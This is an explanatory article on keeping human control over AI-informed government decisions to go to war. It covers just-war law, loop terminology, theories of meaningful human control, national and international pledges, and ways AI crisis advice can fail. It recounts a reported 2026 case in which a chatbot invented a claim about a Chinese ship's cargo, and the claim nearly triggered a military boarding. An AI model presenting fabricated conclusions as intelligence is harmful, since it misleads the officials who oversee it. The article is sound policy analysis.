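# Human control over AI-informed decisions to go to war, and proposals for national AI departments to advise on them

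## How governments decide to use force, and where AI enters

The resort to force is a state's decision to start or join an armed conflict, or to intervene militarily in another country. Governments base such decisions on intelligence about what rivals are doing and on estimates of what would follow from acting or holding back. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now process some of that intelligence before it reaches ministers, and some scholars expect AI to advise on the decision itself. They ask what people would have to understand and be able to change to keep control of the decision, and whether states need new institutions to help. Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany, has proposed that each state create an AI department, an advisory body that would combine technical, political and ethical expertise.

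Lawyers and philosophers distinguish the rules on going to war, *jus ad bellum*, from the rules on how a state fights, *jus in bello*, which cover such matters as the choice of targets and the protection of civilians. A state can break one set of rules while keeping the other, for example by starting an illegal war but committing no war crimes in it. Most public argument about military AI concerns how wars are fought, above all autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Toni Erskine of the Australian National University (ANU) and Steven Miller of Harvard want to move attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

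The central legal rule on the decision to use force is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids states to attack, or threaten to attack, another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and the Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore international peace (Chapter VII). States disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Many accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a threat that might mature years later. A claim of self-defence therefore often rests on a prediction of what an adversary is about to do, and prediction is one of the main things AI developers offer governments.

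### From raw intelligence to an order

Suppose satellite images show a neighbouring state moving armoured units towards a border. Intelligence agencies also collect intercepted communications, reports from informants, shipping and flight data, and social media posts. Analysts compare these sources, discard some, and write an assessment of what the movement means, usually with a stated level of confidence. For weeks, a military exercise can look much like preparation for an invasion in satellite images, so much depends on how the analysts judge the state's intentions.

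Military planners then draw up options and estimate which forces each one needs, how long it would take, how many people it might kill and how the other side would respond. Government lawyers ask whether the facts amount to an armed attack or an imminent one, whether force is necessary, whether the proposed response is proportionate, and who has authority under domestic law to order it. Ministers, often sitting in a cabinet committee or a national security council, weigh this advice against political aims, allies' views and the alternatives to force. The head of government usually makes the final choice.

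Parliaments' powers at this stage vary widely. In Germany, the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered many operations without a declaration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. British and Australian governments can lawfully use force without a parliamentary vote, though British governments have sometimes sought one.

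Real decisions are less orderly than this. Ministers send planners back for other options, lawyers join early or late, and in a crisis the whole sequence may take hours. But officials nearly always condense the material as they pass it up. By the time an assessment reaches the cabinet, hundreds of images and intercepts have become a few paragraphs, and it is hard for ministers to see mistakes made at lower levels.

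### Three points of entry

AI affects these decisions indirectly when agencies use it to collect and analyse intelligence. Software can sort images, translate intercepts or flag unusual patterns in ship movements much faster than a team of analysts. The finding then becomes part of an ordinary assessment, and the minister who relies on it may not know that software contributed to it. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller described AI's effect on decisions to initiate war as "limited and indirect" and predicted that more direct uses would follow.

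A decision-support system would enter more directly, as software that gives predictions, assessments or recommendations to the people who make the final decision. In the border example, it might estimate the probability of an invasion within a month, or compare the adversary's likely reactions to a blockade and to an air strike. In a case similar to the first use, Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty, for a US government client. One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy without a count of the system's false alarms and the attacks it missed. American officials were also warning allies about the Russian build-up by November 2021, at about the same time, based on conventional intelligence.

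With automated self-defence, a state authorises a system in advance to respond to an apparent attack without a human decision at that moment. Navies have long had a narrow version in guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect and fire on an incoming missile automatically. The worry is about systems whose response goes beyond stopping a missile and affects the other state. Erskine and Miller give two examples: an automated reply to a cyber attack, and an encounter between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles that escalates although neither government intended it. In such cases a government would in effect have delegated the start of a conflict to a machine, perhaps without seeing it that way when it switched the system on.

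### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in these arrangements by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses a response and acts.

- With a **human in the loop**, nothing happens until a person acts. Erskine and Miller require that people take an active part in the decision and be the ones to instigate the action.
- With a **human on the loop**, the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
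- With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts and no person has a chance to intervene.

Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, since the software only advises. Automated self-defence puts the human either on the loop, as a supervisor who can cancel a response, or out of it. The difference between the two may depend on time, because a supervisor with two seconds to cancel has little real chance to do so. In a brief for Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala of Monash University treats removing humans from the loop and using AI to inform their decisions as separate risks. In the second case, he is particularly concerned about early-warning assessments, where a person still decides but relies on a machine to assess the threat.

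The vocabulary describes who takes the last step, but not whether that person understood the advice or could have rejected it. Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard, which requires that people understand an outcome, can change it and can answer for it.

Governments have made their firmest promises of human control in nuclear policy. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and it jointly pledged human control with Britain and France the same year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Decisions to use non-nuclear force have received far less attention. Erskine and Miller observe that restraints on AI in those decisions have rarely come up in negotiations. The US-led political declaration of 2023 on military AI dealt with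 weapons systems and the law on the conduct of war. The non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in September 2024 went a little further by mentioning the UN Charter and the danger of a lower threshold for conflict.

### What is in use by late 2026

The United States has the fullest public record, and its most widely deployed AI is mostly office software. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its staff access to GenAI.mil, a platform with a version of Google's Gemini chatbot. It added versions of Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. By then 1.7 million people in a workforce of about 3 million had used the platform, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks later Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, while Harper (2026) put the number of "power users" at about half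 a million. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's own news service, Lopez quoted the department's description of the new ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified work in "planning, policy, logistics and administration". A great many officials who draft papers therefore now have access to a chatbot, but the user counts don't show how much of its output ends up in advice on the use of force.

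AI companies have also moved into classified and operational work. Erskine and Miller list agreements that three of them made in late 2024. Anthropic joined the data-analysis firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to national security users, and Scale AI built a version, Defense Llama, which it promoted for planning operations and understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities. OpenAI formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to enforce on Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The companies' announcements mention helping officials make decisions, which is evidence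 of the products' intended use but doesn't show how anyone has used them.

The heaviest documented use came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. All of this concerned how the war was fought, rather than the decision to start it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that the targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

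An incident that spring came nearer to the decision to use force. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military with the news that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, retells CNN's account of how the report came about:

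1. An analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and produced a conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a finished intelligence report, which went out widely.
4. The military planned an interception. Service members were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely.

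The chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and commanders called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", words that also appear in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged planning. Boarding the ship might not have led to war. If the account is right, it is a clear case of the indirect route, because the software had no authority over anyone and people were in the loop at every step, yet the military launched aircraft on the basis of an invented fact before anyone caught the error.

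Evidence from other countries is more limited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a Chinese firm's claim that it had located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026 by cross-checking large amounts of ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications, but they were still worried about the companies' rise. This kind of analysis would inform a government's assessment of an adversary's preparations well before anyone proposed using force.

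In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump directed US agencies to accelerate the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting and to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". He also ordered testing, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and accountability for commanders and agency heads where AI affects free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The public text contains no rule specific to advice on whether to go to war, but Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain one.

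On the public evidence, the use of AI to advise leaders directly on whether to fight therefore remains mainly a prediction. Erskine and Miller call it "imminent and inevitable", though they concede in the same article that their proposal "remains speculative". They reason that AI already supports decisions in medicine, aviation and criminal justice, that states feel they must match their rivals, and that technology companies now have a commercial interest in military uses. The analogy with medicine is their weakest argument, because a hospital can check a diagnostic system against thousands of later outcomes, while a foreign ministry has only a handful of comparable wars. Their point about rivalry is harder to dismiss. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against their prediction, because governments guard these deliberations closely.

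### The Australian National University project

Most of the proposals for dealing with this prospect come from a single research project, *Anticipating the Future of War*, which Erskine led at ANU from 2022 to 2025 and the Australian Department of Defence funded. The project lists 22 researchers, including Sienknecht, from fields such as law, philosophy, psychology, engineering and mathematics. Erskine and Miller convened workshops in June 2023 and July 2024, and also presented their draft recommendations to senior Australian officials at a one-day roundtable in July 2024. The officials commented on the draft, but the authors alone are responsible for the final text. The convenors described the British International Studies Association's *Computer Says “War”?* (2026), a conference session held that June, as the last stage of the work.

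The project produced two special issues, one in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024 and one in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. Erskine and Miller's 2026 article introduces the second. Both issues cover existing technology, not hypothetical machines that surpass human beings, and their contributors look for benefits as well as dangers. For instance, Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Marcus Holmes of William & Mary argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary may be acting out of fear, provided that it does not displace direct contact between the two sides' leaders.

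Erskine and Miller organised the research around four "complications" that they expect AI to bring to decisions on war. The first is the displacement of human judgement, which could affect deterrence and unintended escalation. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept computer output without enough scrutiny, which can also leave people less able to use their own expertise. The third is algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output, which threatens the legitimacy of a decision that a government has to justify to its citizens and to other states. The fourth is that AI may alter organisational structures and chains of command, for better or worse. CNN's sources described such an organisational problem in the American military, where different parts of the government had adopted different AI tools with no common standard for verifying their output.

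## What meaningful human control requires when AI gives advice

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it was first used to criticise a British government promise. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later the campaign group Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this ruled out very little. Some person always sets the limits of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. British military doctrine of 2011 had described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and had said that this could be legal.

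Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

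Because Article 36 stresses control over individual attacks, it does not consider control meaningful when a person approves a mission and the weapon then makes several attacks, each requiring its own assessment of the target and its surroundings.

### From a light bulb to two general conditions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credited Article 36 with the phrase and tried to define it more precisely. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they used an example from earlier critics of autonomous weapons. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot, but nobody would say they meaningfully control the weapon.

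Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control has three elements. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that their action is lawful. And the military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained the operators, so that their control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre thought some campaigners asked for too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, had called for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack, a standard that even the use of catapults did not meet.

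A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, but Horowitz and Scharre still say that the pilot is in control. Unlike the person with the button, the pilot weighs the sensor data together with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation. The example is relevant to AI advice because it suggests that dependence on machines for information doesn't by itself remove control. But pilots can trust their instruments because engineers have tested them many times in known conditions, and nobody can test a forecast of war in that way.

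In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for a more general account. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can make the process unresponsive to reasons, and brainwashing can mean that it isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include the machines through which people act, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

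Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts they borrowed from Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Let P be the statement that a neighbouring state is preparing to invade. A warning system tracks P if two things hold:

1. If P were false, the system would not report P.
2. If P were true, the system would report P.

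Both are claims about what the system would do in different circumstances, so a good record alone can't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A warning system could similarly learn that tanks near a border plus heavy radio traffic mean invasion, and it would then score a large military exercise just as highly. Probabilistic systems can still satisfy the condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be for their purpose.

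The other half of tracking concerns reasons, so the output should change if the people in charge care about different things. Suppose a government wants above all to avoid a wider war, but its planning software ranks options by the chance of military success. The software may get every fact right and still fail to track the government's reasons.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come before the effects occur, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink.

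The same person has to pass both tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overrate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well. The same problem could arise in a cabinet that has bought a forecasting system from a contractor, if the programmers leave the moral decisions to ministers who overrate the system.

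A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon and guilty of the attack. Likewise, a government could start an illegal war under complete human control.

### When the machine only advises

When a machine gives an assessment instead of firing, Article 36's requirement of a positive human act rules out almost nothing. A head of government who orders an attack always performs such an act, but so does a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. To distinguish them, one has to examine what shaped the leader's options, how much time the leader had, and how well the leader understood the advice.

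The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do little to define meaningful control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using them as a standard. Which term applies to a person depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop covers driving as a whole, but only "on the loop" if it covers the car's speed and its distance from the next vehicle. DiNapoli adds that the language of the loop sets no minimum quality of involvement and doesn't account for what people did earlier in the process. For a decision on war, a loop drawn around the cabinet meeting could include a dozen people, while one drawn around the estimate of the enemy's intentions might include no one who had done more than forward the result.

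Unlike a missile launch, which happens at an identifiable moment, a decision to go to war often builds up over weeks, as a government raises its alert level, moves forces, evacuates an embassy and warns the other side. Each step makes some later choices easier and others harder. If AI advice drove the early steps, careful thought about the last one may come too late. In his brief for Erskine's policy report, Benjamin Zala therefore wants limits on what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, as well as on nuclear launch orders.

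Leaders also need different information. Horowitz and Scharre's test is whether people know enough to judge that their actions are lawful. On the battlefield, that means knowing whether a target is military and how many civilians an attack may kill. Before resorting to force, a leader has to know whether an armed attack is under way or imminent, whether anything short of force would stop it, and whether the planned response is proportionate. A forecast of "an 80 per cent chance of invasion within ten days" is relevant to the first question, but it does not indicate what a phone call, a mediator or a show of strength might still achieve.

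Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how AI advice on targeting can undermine human control even when people still make the decisions. It argues that real judgement depends on training, information, time and procedures, and that AI can weaken all four. Officers who can't see how unreliable an output is end up judging what is lawful from an account of events they can't check. The paper also argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack can't then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

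In one respect, this applies with more force to cabinets, because ministers are further from the raw data than targeting officers are. But outside a nuclear alert, cabinets usually have hours or days to decide, several agencies that report separately, and the chance to ask the other side. If governments use these advantages, human control over the resort to force may be easier to protect than control over targeting.

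Experience with air defence suggests that keeping people in the loop may not be enough to give them meaningful control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reviewed air defence systems of a kind that some 89 states operate. Militaries began to automate these systems in the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. People stayed in or on the loop, but as the machines took over more of the work, operators had little to do until they suddenly had to act, often within a couple of seconds, on the output of a system whose workings they couldn't follow. Bode found that such problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases in 2003 in which forces in Iraq hit aircraft on their own side. A cabinet that meets only after a warning system has raised the alarm has more time than those operators,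 but it too has not followed what the system was doing.

### Conditions that someone could check

Conditions for human control are most useful if a parliamentary committee or later inquiry can check them by reading documents, questioning advisers and reconstructing a timetable, since it can't directly observe what a leader was thinking. The literature on weapons directly supports some of the seven conditions below, and the others are inferences from it.

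1. The leader's advisers know which data and which software lie behind an assessment. This adapts Article 36's requirement of information. In Erskine's report, the lawyer Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia recommends a practical means, contracts that give a defence ministry a clear view of a supplier's data sets, training methods and known limitations.
2. Somebody has tested the system on this kind of question and trained the people who use it. This is Horowitz and Scharre's third element. The engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams of ANU add that governments should decide beforehand which events will require a new risk assessment.
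3. The assessment states its uncertainty, along with the system's past false alarms and missed attacks. This is an inference from the tracking condition, which a bare percentage gives a leader no way to judge.
4. At least one assessment and one course of action come from people who have neither used the system nor seen its output. None of these accounts of control over weapons includes this requirement. It follows from Human Rights Watch's worry about officers who can't test what they see, because a leader who lacks technical knowledge can still compare two independent answers.
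5. The timetable leaves room for dissent. The robot arms control committee asked for "sufficient time for deliberation" on a target. The emphasis on dissent is an inference, since extra hours do little good if nobody uses them to object.
6. The leader can reject the advice and still has something workable to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people who lack the information or options to influence a process are not in control of it. The test of a workable alternative goes a step further than they do.
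7. A named person answers for the use of the advice and understands the system well enough to do so. This combines Article 36's accountability with the tracing condition. Assaad and Williams also want governments to document who is responsible for what.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because few heads of government could explain how a forecasting model works. Horowitz and Scharre allow people to rely on the decisions of others as long as they don't do so blindly. This suggests that an adviser who signs the assessment and expects to be held responsible for it could satisfy the condition. Much of the debate about new institutions, including proposals to put experts in the loop, is about who that adviser should be.

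The fourth condition requires independence, but two teams that use different software will still share any error in the intercepted messages they both rely on. Officials can also mark all seven conditions as met without thinking. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen fears that a government might then satisfy the conditions on paper while its ministers had lost the habit of moral judgement.

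### A decision that passes and one that only appears to

In a hypothetical case, a prime minister and a president each lead a country whose neighbour is massing troops. In both capitals, a warning system estimates an 80 per cent chance of invasion within ten days. Both leaders order an air strike on the bridges that the invaders would need.

The prime minister's intelligence chief explains that the figure rests mainly on satellite images and railway traffic. Over five years of trials and use, the system has given three such warnings, and two turned out to be exercises. A separate team of trained analysts, who haven't seen the figure, put the chance at about even because they can find no field hospitals near the border. The foreign minister argues for waiting, and the cabinet waits two days. In that time, reconnaissance aircraft photograph field hospitals and live ammunition moving forward.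 Meanwhile, the army has drawn up a plan without the software to reinforce the border instead of striking first. The prime minister chooses the strike and signs a statement of her reasons. The intelligence chief, who knows the system's weaknesses, signs for how the forecast was used.

Her decision meets all seven conditions. It may still be illegal, because many states would deny that an invasion was imminent enough to justify striking first.

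The president's file looks more impressive because it contains three options, a legal opinion, and a second AI system's confirmation of the forecast. But the planners assumed the invasion was coming and produced all three options with the same software, and each is a version of striking first. The lawyers treated the forecast as fact. The second system used the same satellite feed as the first. The president has 40 minutes to decide, because the recommended plan depends on attacking before dawn. He asks whether anyone objects. Nobody does, because nobody in the room knows what the 80 per cent figure is based on, and he signs.

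The official record would show a human in the loop, a positive act and an accountable head of state. Yet the people in the room don't know the sources behind the AI's advice, and its uncertainty is given as a single number. They have no independent assessment and no time to produce one. The president has the legal power to refuse but no plan for what happens if he does. He will be held accountable for the strike even though he doesn't understand the system, and the contractor's engineers who do understand it don't expect to be held accountable for anything.

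Even if the neighbour really was about to invade, the president's decision would still be flawed, because the president would have ordered the strike whether or not the invasion was real. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a similar case to explain why a true belief can fall short of knowledge. A viewer believes that Roger Federer has won this year's Wimbledon after watching what is actually a recording of last year's final, shown during a rain break. Federer had won this year too, but the viewer would have believed the same if he had lost.

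American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026, and as CNN describes it, the case met only some of the conditions in the same test. The analyst's report failed on sources and independence because the analyst used AI first to reach the conclusion and then to write it up. Officials still had time to look again and authority to call off the operation, and by CNN's account that was enough to stop it.

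### Control, judgement or oversight

Governments disagree about how to word the requirement for human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation, which suits a military that already uses many automated systems. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, preferred "control" because it was more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment", and thought "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of that control. Article 36 itself has accepted "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary" in place of "meaningful", and "judgement" or "involvement" in place of "control", as ways of expressing much the same idea. DiNapoli thinks the positions are closer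 than the dispute suggests because, in his view, the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in targeting, though in a disjointed form.

International texts have added other wordings. Bode cites "human-machine interaction" from the principles that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019. States at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, promised "human oversight", and the US-led declaration of the same year refers to senior officials who "effectively and appropriately oversee" military AI.

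The choice between "judgement", "control" and "oversight" matters when AI gives advice on war. "Judgement" names the faculty most at risk, because a leader who follows a forecast without question still controls the armed forces but may have stopped judging. But a government could claim that cabinet deliberation alone satisfies a duty of judgement. "Control" more naturally covers the people who bought the system, chose its data and decided what to ask it. "Oversight" is the weakest of the three, since officials can oversee a programme for years without examining any decision it influenced.

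A more basic objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anybody. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means, and might even lead to bad policy. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* supports requiring meaningful human control over all weapons but calls the existing standard useless, and potentially harmful, until someone refines it. It proposes a three-factor test. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds no consensus on where the threshold lies.

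Supporters answer that vague terms can be useful in diplomacy and law. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, credits the phrase with "constructive ambiguity". States that would never agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins can still discuss how much control people should have. Article 36 observed that nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive in relation to military advantage, but that the rule against excessive harm works because people apply it, argue about it and respond to one another's decisions. The terms "imminent" and "necessary" in the law on going to war work the same way.

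Both replies are reasonable for weapons but weaker for advice. Debate can make a vague standard more precise only if people know about the cases, and governments rarely publish the deliberations behind a decision to use force. Bode's work also suggests that when a text doesn't specify the quality of control required, states settle it through practice. In air defence, they came to accept operators who had seconds to decide and little idea of what the system was doing. If governments adopt AI advice before they agree what control over it requires, their practice may set the standard. This is the best reason to prefer a list of specific conditions, even a disputed one, to the phrase "meaningful human control" alone.

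### What states have promised

The UN Charter sets binding limits on when states may use force, whatever technology they use to decide. No treaty requires them to keep human control over the advice behind that decision. The main pledges address this subject more closely but have less legal weight.

| Text | Does it reach the decision to go to war? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | Yes, but it has no rule on how a government weighs its advice | Yes |
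| US nuclear policy, 2022 and 2024 | Only for the use of nuclear weapons | National policy, which a president can change |
| Joint pledge by the US, Britain and France, 2022 | Only for the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | No, it concerns weapons and the conduct of war | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | In part, through its references to escalation and the UN Charter | No |
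| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Only for the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Possibly, since it looks beyond autonomous weapons | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Yes, on the American account | No |

The nuclear pledges contain the most relevant wording. The United States promised in its 2024 guidance to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and the Seoul Blueprint has almost the same phrase. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order back to the intelligence and warnings behind it. At that earlier stage, the promise requires only that a human be present, which has the weaknesses that DiNapoli describes. The pledges also leave out nearly every war that states start, since those begin with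 conventional weapons.

The REAIM summits moved some way towards the wider question and then lost support. Erskine and Miller report that 51 countries had signed the US-led declaration by November 2023. The Seoul Blueprint, which came closer to addressing the decision to start a war, had 61 supporters in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

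Most United Nations work on military AI since 2013 has dealt with autonomous weapons. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Erskine's policy report was one of the submissions, and the Secretary-General published a summary in June 2025. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 between states and other interested groups. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions. It also complained that recent declarations rely on an abstract language of "responsibility", which may obscure duties that states already have. Its own proposals are about attacks within a war, so even among critics of military AI, the decision to start a war gets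 little attention.

Erskine and Miller offer several reasons for this. Diplomats look for harm where a weapon is used, and software that writes assessments does not look like part of an attack. Much of this software also has civilian uses. Governments discuss war in secret and don't want outsiders to regulate those discussions. Few people have seen AI advise a cabinet on war, so the subject is easy to leave off an agenda. Erskine and Miller conclude that regulators must deal with "the cognitive pipeline through which war decisions are shaped", but do not say how.

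The most recent promise is the broadest and the least clear. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, states that he also said humans should take part in any military decision made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Starting a war is a major military operation, so on Bessent's account the understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear force, unlike the one between Biden and Xi.

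The Chinese account was more general, calling for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). A November 2026 Voice of America report on the talks found no written statement from either side that contained the military agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" is also a low standard, because it covers both the person with the light bulb and the president with 40 minutes.

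An earlier, more modest agreement may do more for human control in practice. In September 2026 China and the US agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A leader who receives an alarming forecast could use such a channel to ask the other side what its forces are doing. The other side might lie, but its answer would come from outside the system that produced the forecast.

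## How AI advice in a crisis can go wrong

A forecast of war can be wrong because the data were poor, the software handled them badly, an enemy tampered with them, or two rival systems reacted to each other. AI isn't yet known to advise leaders directly on going to war, so in *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagined a system that does and traced how it might fail.

In one example, a group of models compares readings from a network of sensors with a peacetime baseline and flags missile launches, weapons fire or heavy traffic on strategic routes. A second group searches intelligence reports, news, policy briefs and transcripts for anything unusual. Together, the two groups produce a threat analysis for the leader. A third group combines this analysis with maps, military resources and records of the adversary's movements, and suggests ways to use force. The leader also has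 human advisers and can ignore the system.

### Peacetime data and rare events

In this example, the records of the adversary's movements come from peacetime, and people labelled them for civilian purposes. Suppose a brigade has spent every weekend for five years in its barracks. The model will predict that it is there this weekend too, but brigades change their habits when a state is preparing for war. Assaad and Williams warn that a wrong estimate of where the enemy is and where it will go next could lead to an unnecessary and ineffective use of force. They cite Lavender, the software Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza, as evidence that militaries rely on data labelled in a civilian setting. Technology companies often send labelling work to people in Kenya, India or the Philippines, who may know little about the region in question.

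More data would help with ordinary movements but much less with the outbreak of war, because there are few comparable wars to test a model on. Assaad and Williams conclude that a realistic test may be impossible until leaders have acted on the advice and seen the consequences.

People have also had to judge events without precedent. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the report as a false alarm, partly because a real American attack would almost certainly have been much larger. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says it's "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine pointed towards immediate retaliation. Petrov had no earlier nuclear attack to compare with the report, so he thought about what an attacker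 would want to achieve. Software that only compares sensor readings with past readings couldn't do this. A language model might, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, but that writing includes the doctrine Petrov disregarded.

Erskine and Miller object to calling a language model's false statements mistakes. The model predicts which symbol is likely to come next and has no separate aim of telling the truth, so in their view it "always make[s] things up", and sometimes the result matches reality. This is a fair warning against treating fluent prose as considered judgement, but a government can't learn from it how often a model is right.

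### Three kinds of complexity

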